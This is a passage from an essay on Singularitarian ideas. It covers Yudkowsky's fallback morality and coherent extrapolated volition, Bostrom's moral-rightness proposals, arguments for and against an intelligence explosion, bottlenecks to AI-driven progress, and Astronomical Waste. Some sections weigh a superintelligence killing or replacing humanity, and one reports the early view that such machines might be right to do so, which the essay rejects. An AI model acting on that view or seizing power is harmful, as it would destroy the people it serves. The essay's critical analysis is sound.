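Yudkowsky came to accept a similar safeguard in 2000, for reasons he described in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. He still believed that building a superintelligence was right if anything was, but it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed even if life was meaningless. He first thought that if nothing was right, respecting their preference would not be right either. But those people would have a motive to oppose his project and support one that respected their preference.

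One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who had funded the start of the Singularity Institute and presumably did not want to die in either case. Yudkowsky did not want to take Atkins's money under false pretences, so he began to design a "fallback morality" for an AI that failed to find an objective one. He thought this was a minor fix, but it made him work out for the first time how to put a morality into a machine. He later judged that this mattered more than his reasons for doing it.

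The Principles date from this halfway stage. By the revision of April 2001, Yudkowsky was no longer sure of his earlier view that a superintelligence would be kind. He still thought it would probably be "super-ethical", but he did not know whether its ethics would look anything like love. He therefore refused to hope for an Apotheosis, his name for endless life and growth for everyone, that went against the "ultimate good", but he would choose Apotheosis if there was no ultimate good.

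Apotheosis means growth in intelligence and strength of personality, which Yudkowsky contrasted with a sterile round of physical pleasures. His essay *Singularity Fun Theory* discusses one obstacle to it. Someone who has worked out how to solve a Rubik's Cube may enjoy solving another, but not nearly as much. To have as much fun again, she needs a new kind of puzzle, so endless fun requires endless novelty. But smarter minds are better at recognizing that a seemingly new puzzle is essentially an old one. If minds grow faster than the supply of problems that are new to them, growth could make life duller.

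Because Yudkowsky put the ultimate good first, he had to consider that it might not include people. He used the name "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god associated with destruction, for a Singularity that would kill everyone but that humanity might still share as a goal. He thought dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnology war. He did not recommend this outcome and called it much less attractive than Apotheosis.

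Whether the Shiva-Singularity is a noble sacrifice or a senseless massacre depends entirely on what replaces humanity. The successors might love, learn and enjoy their lives more deeply than people ever have, or they might be machines that cover the Earth with paperclips. The second outcome is clearly not "something better", but in the Principles Yudkowsky offered no independent way to tell the two apart. He suggested that if superintelligences broke people up for spare atoms, they might be right to do so, and that people enhanced enough to understand the issues would agree and kill themselves. If the orthogonality thesis is true, this deference is misplaced, because a machine's indifference to people is no evidence that people do not matter.

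The comparison with dying of old age is also weaker for young people. A man who expects to die soon anyway might accept the Shiva-Singularity for himself, but his reasons don't give him the right to accept it for any grandchildren, who could otherwise live another eighty years.

### What people would want

Friendly AI began as the fallback and became the main plan. Early in 2002, Yudkowsky called his FAQ on the meaning of life "a bit obsolete" in light of *Creating Friendly AI*, and by the end of 2004 he wrote that he had been wrong to think superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent. If a machine would not become benevolent by itself, its designers had to decide what benevolence was.

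In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine should do what humanity would want if "we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". "Volition" here means what a person would choose with a better understanding. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. His decision is box A and his volition is box B, so a friend who hands him box A has not helped him.

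Other corrections involve more than fixing a factual mistake. Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve and tells everyone that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, the thought of the murder would horrify him. The machine would conclude that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. It would also try to work out how people would influence one another as they matured, because nobody forms their wishes alone.

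Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how much to trust such a prediction. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's volition is. "Muddle" is how much the volition contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the correction about the diamond at once, so its distance is short. If the distance were long, he would not understand his own volition.

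The machine then looks for wishes on which people's volitions agree. It considers how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. It should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, the machine should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

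Yudkowsky meant all this only as a starting point. Humanity's volition could replace the procedure with a different one, or with no superintelligence at all. Two days after writing his rules for weighing agreement, he decided that they might make such a replacement too difficult, and said so in the same essay. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

He preferred this procedure to a short list of moral principles because such a list would be incomplete. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and if programmers managed to give a machine ten of them, it would override the rest, perhaps by protecting everyone from harm at the cost of their liberty. The programmers could also be wrong about the ten. People once regarded slavery as normal, and some practice that seems harmless today may horrify later generations. A fixed list would preserve such a mistake, but a procedure that follows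 people's moral growth could correct it.

### Whose wishes, and why obey them?

Under this proposal, only the volitions of people alive at the time count at the start. Later generations and chimpanzees are included only if the volition of those people includes them. If nearly everyone would approve of some cruelty to animals even after full reflection, the machine would have no reason to stop it.

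A six-month-old baby does not want to grow up, so a machine that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into a superhuman infant. Yudkowsky would let everyone else's wishes decide the baby's future, and he admitted that this allows a majority to overrule an individual. He considered extrapolating each person's volition separately but rejected this as a first step. He argued that a collective procedure could give individuals full control of their lives, but an individual one could not undo its own rules.

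He hoped that many conflicts would disappear as people learned more and grew closer together. To show that even enemies might accept the procedure, he imagined al-Qaeda terrorists deciding what advice to give an atheist who was building a superintelligence. The atheist would never follow an instruction to obey the Qur'an, so they would tell him not to trust his present self and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. To be consistent, they would have to follow the same advice. This is an attractive argument for fairness, but the terrorists accept the procedure because they expect Islam to triumph, and the atheist accepts it because he expects something else. They might no longer agree if they saw the result.

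Some conflicts may also remain however much people learn. Suppose that, after full reflection, half of humanity wants to abolish death and the other half believes a good life has to end. The machine could let each person choose, if both sides would accept that. If they would not, humanity would have no coherent volition on the matter, and the machine would not deliver one of the largest benefits Singularitarians expect from it.

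The result might also depend on how the programmers initially define volition. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable definitions could lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. There would then be no single answer to what humanity would want.

Yudkowsky discussed a safeguard called a Last Judge, someone who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. But a visitor from the America of 1800 might be appalled by the America of 2000, including the parts that are moral progress. Yudkowsky thought even the best future was guaranteed to contain something that would horrify people today. A judge who vetoed whatever shocked her could therefore block an improvement, but she would be no safeguard if she ignored her horror.

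Even if the result is clear, there is still the question of why anyone should accept it as good. Yudkowsky answered that people already use the same method. They think a question through, try to imagine what they would conclude if they were wiser, and call that the right answer. If some moral argument would convince everyone who heard it with an open mind, the machine would find it by extrapolating how people would think, but it would miss a moral truth that no human could care about.

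The method also gives a non-human mind no reason to accept it. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* argued that human morality is better than an alien's only "in the sense that it is ours", and that the human value of respecting other values contradicts itself if people apply it fully.

Someone whose wishes lose in the extrapolation faces a similar problem. She may have reason to accept the result if she cares about fairness, but if she does not, what most of humanity would want gives her no reason to accept it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky denied that his plan amounted to declaring total war on the rest of humanity. He described himself as strongly individualistic and wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. That makes his intentions more reassuring, but it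 does not give the person who loses a reason to regard the outcome as good.

### Rightness and permissibility

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom returned to the idea that a machine could discover what is good, but he did not assume that the discovery would motivate it. In his "moral rightness" proposal, designers give the machine the goal of doing whatever is morally right and leave it to find out what that is. The proposal is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because the machine looks for moral truth to achieve its goal, just as a paperclip machine looks for iron.

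The proposal removes some of the difficulties of coherent extrapolated volition. Designers do not have to decide whose wishes count or how much agreement is enough, and the machine would not carry out a wicked wish even if all of humanity shared it. But they still have to convey what "morally right" means, so the problem of recognizing the good remains. Bostrom suggested that if there are no moral truths, the machine could follow humanity's extrapolated volition or shut itself down.

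He also pointed out that people might hate what is right. Suppose morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible. The machine might then turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever material produces pleasure most efficiently. People might ask to keep the Milky Way and leave the machine the other hundred billion galaxies, but a machine that insisted on the best outcome would have to refuse them even this small share.

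His "moral permissibility" proposal is less demanding. The machine chooses, from the morally permissible actions, one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer.

| Goal | If humanity, on reflection, wants something wrong | If the morally best act would kill everyone against their wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The machine does it. | The machine refuses. |
| Moral rightness | The machine refuses. | The machine does it, if the best act is the only right one. |
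| Moral permissibility | The machine refuses. | The machine refuses, unless nothing less than the best is permissible. |

Most people think an act can be permissible without being the best one available. Someone who spends a spare evening with friends instead of at a soup kitchen has done nothing wrong. If most people are right about this, a machine built on moral permissibility could let humanity keep its galaxy. But if strict utilitarians are right that people are always obliged to do what produces the most welfare, the two moral proposals lead to the same massacre. Moral permissibility therefore protects people only if morality allows the machine to follow their preferences, and it would still be difficult to work out what those preferences would be.

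### Three readers

Whether someone thinks superintelligence would do the most good depends on what they think has value. Hedonists believe that pleasure is good and pain is bad, whoever feels them. People with person-affecting views believe that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and in a common version they don't count creating a happy person as a benefit to that person. People with suffering-focused views give priority to reducing suffering, and in the strictest version nothing else counts.

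Suppose a superintelligence could bring about one of three futures. In the first, everyone now alive lives on and grows without end. In the second, it painlessly kills everyone and creates a trillion minds that feel only bliss. In the third, humanity grows to a trillion people, and one in a thousand of them lives in misery.

| Future | Hedonist | Person-affecting reader | Suffering-focused reader (strict) |
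|---|---|---|---|
| Endless growth for the living | Very good | Best of the three | Good, if suffering ends |
| Blissful successors replace humanity | Possibly the best | A catastrophe | Good, since nobody suffers |
| A trillion people, few of them miserable | Very good, if most are happy | Good only as far as existing people gain | Possibly worse than today |

A hedonist has good reason to rank work on superintelligence very highly, especially if future minds count as much as living ones. But she might accept the Shiva-Singularity. By her standard, a machine that gave up a trillion blissful minds to protect living people would sacrifice a great deal of good.

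People who hold a person-affecting view can also rank the work highly, since ending disease and ageing would enormously benefit people who already exist. They have no reason to sacrifice these people for their successors, however happy, and they take even a small risk that the machine kills everyone very seriously, because it would kill the people they want to help.

The suffering-focused reader has the most reason to hesitate. If one in ten of the eight billion people now alive were miserable, that would be 800 million people. In the third future only one in a thousand is miserable, but that is a billion people. By her own standard, she may therefore do more good by working to prevent a superintelligence from creating suffering than by helping to bring about the vast and mostly happy civilization that other Singularitarians hope for.

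## Would greater intelligence solve humanity's problems?

The case for superintelligence depends on the claims that intelligence can be used to create greater intelligence and that greater intelligence would solve humanity's problems. A Singularitarian could give up the first claim, since a machine that became superhuman over many decades could still cure diseases. But this would greatly weaken the argument that a few designers can settle the future with one early choice, because people would have time to notice and correct a mistake. Giving up the second claim would remove the main reason to build the machine.

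### When the researchers run on the machines

The simplest argument that intelligence builds on itself concerns only speed. Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) traces it to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) by the AI researcher Solomonoff, whose forecasts put self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045. Yudkowsky gave a version in a few lines in 1996.

Suppose that researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the two years' worth after that in six months. The total is

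2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

In theory, the computers' speed doubles infinitely many times in four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out, but he thinks the process could still bring computers to the physical limits of speed, which are probably far beyond the speed of the human brain.

The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each instead takes k times as much as the one before, then each doubling takes k/2 times as long as the last, because the researchers are twice as fast after each doubling.

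| k | First four doublings, in years | Time until computers are about 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 227 years |

With k = 1.5, the tenth doubling takes 38 times as much research as the first, yet the infinite series of doublings still ends after eight years. With k = 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and progress continues at a steady pace. With k = 3, progress slows down. Research can therefore become much harder without preventing an explosion, as long as its difficulty grows more slowly than the researchers' speed.

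The argument also assumes that all of the work speeds up. Suppose that k = 1, but every doubling includes a fixed half-year for building chip factories. Infinitely many doublings could then no longer fit into a finite time, because each would take at least half a year. But ten doublings would still take only about eight years, instead of twenty at today's pace. An obstacle of this size would prevent a literal singularity but still allow a very rapid revolution.

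### Chalmers's argument

A mind that thinks faster does not necessarily think better. Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, reconstructed Good's argument to cover the quality of thought as well. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

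1. There will be AI of human level within centuries.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a successful ban.

Chalmers supports the premise about human-level AI in two ways. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He then argues that human-level AI would lead to AI+ because people can usually improve a method that works. Biological reproduction is an exception, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies, but programmers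 can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

The step to AI++ depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, the improvements never stop, yet together they add only about 21 per cent.

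Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that small differences in ability can make a large difference to what people design. He suggested that Alan Turing was not vastly more able than an average person, yet Turing helped to design the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Chalmers was more worried that people would decide not to build such machines, or that somebody would stop them.

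Chalmers also showed that the argument needs only some ability that helps its owner build systems with more of the same ability, not a single quantity called intelligence. Programming is a plausible candidate. An explosion in programming ability would matter to everyone else only if it brought other abilities with it, such as skill in medicine or in making peace. He thought the machines might not need these abilities themselves, as long as they could build other systems that had them.

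The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, which rules out such a series. This is correct, but the objection then becomes that machines may not manage a step of that size every time. Chalmers agreed that the proportionality thesis was the key issue, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it.

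A teacher at one of his talks suggested a parody. Let a superteacher be someone we have taught to teach better than anyone alive. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and because human brains can absorb only so much. Machine designers may not face the same limits, but showing this requires evidence about machines, because the form of Good's argument does not guarantee it.

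### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) attacked the proportionality thesis. He granted that machines may come to rival human intelligence, but doubted that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude beyond ours. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compared such projections to a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth to an infinite number of people by 2026.

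He found two faults in Chalmers's example of Turing. It comes from the earliest days of computing, before anybody had used up the easy ideas, so it tells us little about the hundredth generation of machines. It also confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but could not have done his work.

Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas become harder to find, just as the fish left in a pond are the hardest to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but only by spending far more on research, whose productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that machines cannot escape this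 problem, because the difficulty lies in the remaining ideas, not in the people looking for them.

The numbers for chips are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they seem. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period. An eighteen-fold rise in difficulty over 21 doublings means that each took about 1.14 times as much research as the last, far below the threshold of 2 in the speed argument. If the chip designers had been programs whose speed doubled with every doubling of transistors, their progress would have exploded despite the falling productivity. Thorstad therefore needs more than evidence that ideas become harder to find, although the example doesn't show that an explosion is likely, because the real designers were people who needed laboratories and factories.

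He has another reason to doubt that better hardware would help so much. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear improvement. But whether improvement looks linear depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. Chess players measure skill in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten times as much in a match as the weaker player. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers similarly conceded that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. Finding out whether AI research will accelerate requires measuring how much sooner a better machine finds the next improvement.

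Thorstad's remaining objections are about bottlenecks and physics. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Chips also need energy and factories, and a transistor cannot shrink much below the size of a few atoms. These are good reasons to expect growth to stop eventually, but the Singularitarian argument only requires growth to continue well past the human level. Chalmers replied to similar doubts that evolution is unlikely to have stopped close to the highest possible intelligence.

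Evolution may also offer some evidence about returns to intelligence. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that human ancestors could have kept evolving larger brains only if the benefit of extra brain tissue was increasing, presumably because the wiring was improving too. This counts against the idea that returns had already fallen off below the human level, but it does not show what happens above that level.

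Thorstad is persuasive against confident predictions that machines will go from human level to superintelligence within days. He does not show that the difficulty of AI research grows faster than AI improves that research, and nobody could have measured that in 2010.

### The feedback loop in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research for economists to try to estimate whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this self-sustaining acceleration and derive a condition for it based on the product of three quantities.

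The first factor is the return to research. Each year recently, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen to about a third of what it was the year before, while research effort has roughly tripled. Algorithms have therefore improved in proportion to effort, which gives a return of 1. In the speed argument's terms, k is about 2, and each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much research as the last.

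The next factor is how much AI systems improve when their algorithms become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They find that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which they write in their formula as 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency.

The last factor is how much one extra point adds to research effort. They had almost no direct evidence for it, but they could calculate how large it would need to be. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, the product exceeds 1 only if each point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

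To see how close the industry was, they compared two of Anthropic's models that stood 16 points apart. When the earlier one came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that a recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9 per cent a point, so the product is

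1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

On this estimate, doubling efficiency yields machines that raise research effort by about half, but research effort must double to produce the next doubling of efficiency. The feedback is real, but too weak to keep progress accelerating without more people and chips. The true figure could well be lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, and faster engineers do not shorten the time spent waiting for computers.

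The estimate could also be too low, because it averages over a period in which AI's usefulness was rising. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the return on recent points would be about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the return has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

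The threshold is uncertain too. Their figure for algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 estimate, but a 2026 estimate covering the whole process of building a model puts the improvement at tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and a return of 9 per cent would exceed it. But effort has probably grown faster as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without better data from the companies, nobody can say with confidence whether returns exceed the threshold.

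Other evidence is mixed. Two Anthropic staff members compared the choices that AI and human researchers made at decision points in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview chose better than the humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. AI systems generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimization problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

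Experiments may be the tightest bottleneck. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and other preparatory work, and 10 per cent into the final training of its models. If a new idea still needs a month on thousands of chips to test, researchers who think a hundred times faster will mostly have to wait. Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think growth spurts are likely, in which AI rapidly improves whatever it is good at improving until the rest of the process holds it back.

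Rapid AI progress does not by itself show that AI self-improvement is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of systems, and if it is below 1, the effects of each improvement die away. Progress can be very fast even when the number is below 1, if companies keep adding chips and staff. The number can also pass 1 some time before anyone notices an acceleration.

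Even a true intelligence explosion might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that improve algorithms from those that the wider economy needs. A machine can try thousands of versions of a program and keep the fastest because speed is easy to check, but it is much harder to check whether a school reform works. Cunningham and colleagues expect a self-sustaining acceleration to come first in fields such as software and mathematics, where results are easy to check. That would be the situation Chalmers worried about, in which one ability grows explosively but the abilities people care about do not grow with it.

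### From an idea to a cure

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four for laboratory research and six for trials in patients. A superintelligence that did the laboratory work instantly would reduce the total to six years, making the project only 1.67 times as fast. A machine that did the laboratory work ten times as fast would reduce the total to 6.4 years, less than five months longer than with the superintelligence.

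This calculation covers how long one drug takes, but a superintelligence might still produce far more drugs. If one in ten drugs that enter trials works, and better design raises that to five in ten, the same number of patients and doctors would yield five times as many treatments. The machine could also shorten trials, perhaps by predicting from an early blood test who will recover. But a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, unless somebody discovers a reliable earlier sign, and people would need other evidence that the sign is reliable.

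Software ought to be a much easier case, because it has no patients and few regulators. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI tools had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching increase in downloads. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 per cent if coding were a little over a third of the work and the other tasks took as long as before. Those tasks include deciding what to build, testing it and getting other people to agree to the changes.

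The download figures matter most, because software has to be used to solve problems. They may be less discouraging than they look, since users can take time to find new programs and much of the extra code may serve companies internally, where nobody counts downloads. But in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

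These findings are about tools that help human workers, whereas a superintelligence might do the testing and persuading as well. But the findings are still evidence against the idea that problems disappear in proportion to the intelligence applied to them.

### How much intelligence can do about a bottleneck

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a careful optimistic case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or field. Amodei suggested asking how much more people could achieve with extra intelligence, and called the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force gains little from extra pilots if it has no planes for them. Similarly, extra intelligence achieves little where something else is in short supply.

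Amodei listed several things other than intelligence that could limit progress. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, some fields lack data, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits constrain what people do, and physics sets limits on everything. But he thought that greater intelligence would make it possible to get around many of these limits over time, for instance by designing better experiments. He expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. A speed-up of about ten times is enormous, but far smaller than one would expect from the speed argument.

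One of his reasons was that major discoveries often come long after people have what they need to make them. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realized it could edit genes. Better thinking might have saved much of that time. He also argued that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect an effect. A drug that cured nearly everyone would need far fewer.

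Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that slow adoption limits how quickly AI can transform the economy. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from the adoption of those products by people and organizations. Invention can be fast, but adoption depends on how quickly people can change their habits, rules and institutions. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about four decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic transformation to take decades too.

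Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist but disagree about whether a sufficiently intelligent machine could remove them. History supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since better tools have rarely let people skip the slow work of reorganizing. But an electric motor could not redesign a factory. If an AI could plan the new factory, train its workers and run the machines, the delay might shrink considerably. It might shrink less where the delay has a purpose. Drug regulators, for example, wait for evidence to protect patients from a drug designer's confident mistakes, and a superintelligent designer would also have to earn their trust.

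The disagreement matters to a donor mainly because it affects how soon a benevolent superintelligence could end most disease. If Amodei is right, that could happen within the lifetimes of people who are now middle-aged, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, many of them will die before it does, and a programme that cures or protects people now is worth much more by comparison.

### Knowledge, resources and agreement

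Whether greater intelligence would help also depends on why a problem remains unsolved. Nobody knows how to cure Alzheimer's disease. Doctors know how to cure blindness from cataracts, but millions of people remain blind because they cannot reach or afford a surgeon. When two peoples each claim sole control of the same holy site, a discovery or more money may not help end the dispute.

Intelligence helps most directly by supplying missing knowledge, and AI visibly did so in 2026. That October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors. Checking a formal proof requires no laboratory and very little trust in whoever found it, so mathematics is close to the best case for turning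 intelligence into reliable knowledge.

AI's contribution is harder to measure in biology. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The discovery may be sound, but the dispute makes it hard to tell how much Claude added. Any count of discoveries "by AI" would have the same problem wherever people and machines work together. Even a discovery made entirely by AI would need experiments and trials before it could help patients.

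A lack of resources is often partly a lack of knowledge. If somebody invented a cheap device that let a nurse remove cataracts, the same budget would cure many more people. If machines could build and run the factories that make the devices, the cost might fall almost to nothing. This is the strongest reason to think superintelligence would help the poor, but such production would need robots, energy and raw materials as well as good ideas. Somebody would also have to decide that the poor will get the devices. The world already produces enough food for everyone, but people still starve, often because of war or because they cannot pay.

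Problems of agreement are the hardest for the Singularitarian. Some rest on mistakes. Two countries that share a river might both gain from a treaty that neither has thought of, and a clever mediator could find it. Cheap desalination might make the water not worth fighting over. But if two groups each want a holy site so that the other cannot have it, no arrangement satisfies both. A superintelligence could persuade one side to change its wishes or force it to give way. Whether either would be a solution depends on the standard of good one uses.

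The Singularity Institute's view that problems persist mainly because people lack the intelligence or the time to think fits Alzheimer's disease well, cataracts only partly, and the holy site hardly at all. Most large problems have a mix of causes. Malaria persists because there is no fully effective vaccine, because poor countries have too little money for nets and clinics, and because wars keep health workers out. A benevolent superintelligence could greatly reduce malaria, but how soon and how completely would depend on what people let it do.

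### What an aligned machine would leave to people

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against the "all or nothing" view that everything depends on alignment, meaning whether a superintelligence's goals match those its builders intend. Many people who expect superintelligence hold this view. They believe that humanity will permanently lose control if alignment fails, and that an aligned superintelligence will solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and that this speed is itself a source of danger.

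MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that progress could be this fast because the research effort AI can supply may grow by a factor of 25 a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. Once the two are roughly equal, total effort would rise very quickly. The bottlenecks described above still apply, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be much faster in mathematics and computational biology than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

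To show what such a decade would be like, they imagine the events from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the start of the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The effect would be much the same if technology advanced at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

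A superintelligent adviser could help a president in that position, but only if it already exists and he trusts it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some dangers will come before aligned superintelligence does. For example, an AI that is brilliant at biology but well short of superintelligence might help somebody design a plague. Bostrom argues for building superintelligence early so that it can protect people from other technologies, but it can't protect them from weapons that arrive before it does.

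Critics also worry about who would control a superintelligence. If "aligned" means that it does what its owner wants, then perfect alignment could let one company or government take power over everyone else. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would avoid this problem because its goals would come from humanity rather than its owner. But its builders would have to choose to give it those goals when they could instead build a machine that obeys them.

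Some solutions are also possible only before superintelligence exists. Rival countries might agree today to share power and wealth after it arrives, since none of them knows which will build it first. The country that builds it will then have much less reason to sign. Similarly, people could start now on laws about who owns resources in space, or what rights conscious machines would have. The early Singularitarians thought that most work could wait for a better mind to do it. That may be true of a proof or a new drug, but a treaty that depends on nobody knowing who will win has to be signed before superintelligence is built.

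## How large is the payoff, and what does the sum assume?

To compare a gift towards benevolent superintelligence with other gifts, a donor has to estimate a product:

value of the added effort = (value of a good outcome − value of what would happen otherwise) × (change in the probability of the good outcome).

The part in the first brackets is the stakes. Singularitarians reached very large products in different ways. Bostrom used stakes so large that a tiny change in probability was enough to produce one. Singularity Institute staff usually counted only the people then alive, but claimed that a small amount of money could change the probability by a surprising amount.

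### Ten trillion lives a second

Stars burn fuel that nobody uses. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from this fact and argues that an advanced civilization could use the energy to support people, so every year humanity stays on one planet has a cost in lives that nobody gets to live. He calculated the cost for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he took to contain 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. He supposed that computers built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then run

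10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

human minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so a second of delay costs roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom gives as about 10²⁹.

He also offered a more cautious figure for readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person. If ten billion biological humans lived around each star, each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He mentioned a rival estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives a century but thought it unsuitable as a lower bound. It assumes that people could use all the wasted energy, and no known technology comes close to doing that.

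Physics supports only part of this calculation.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, which burn whether or not anyone uses them. | Astronomy |
| A star can power 10⁴² operations a second. | Designs for molecular machinery that nobody has built |
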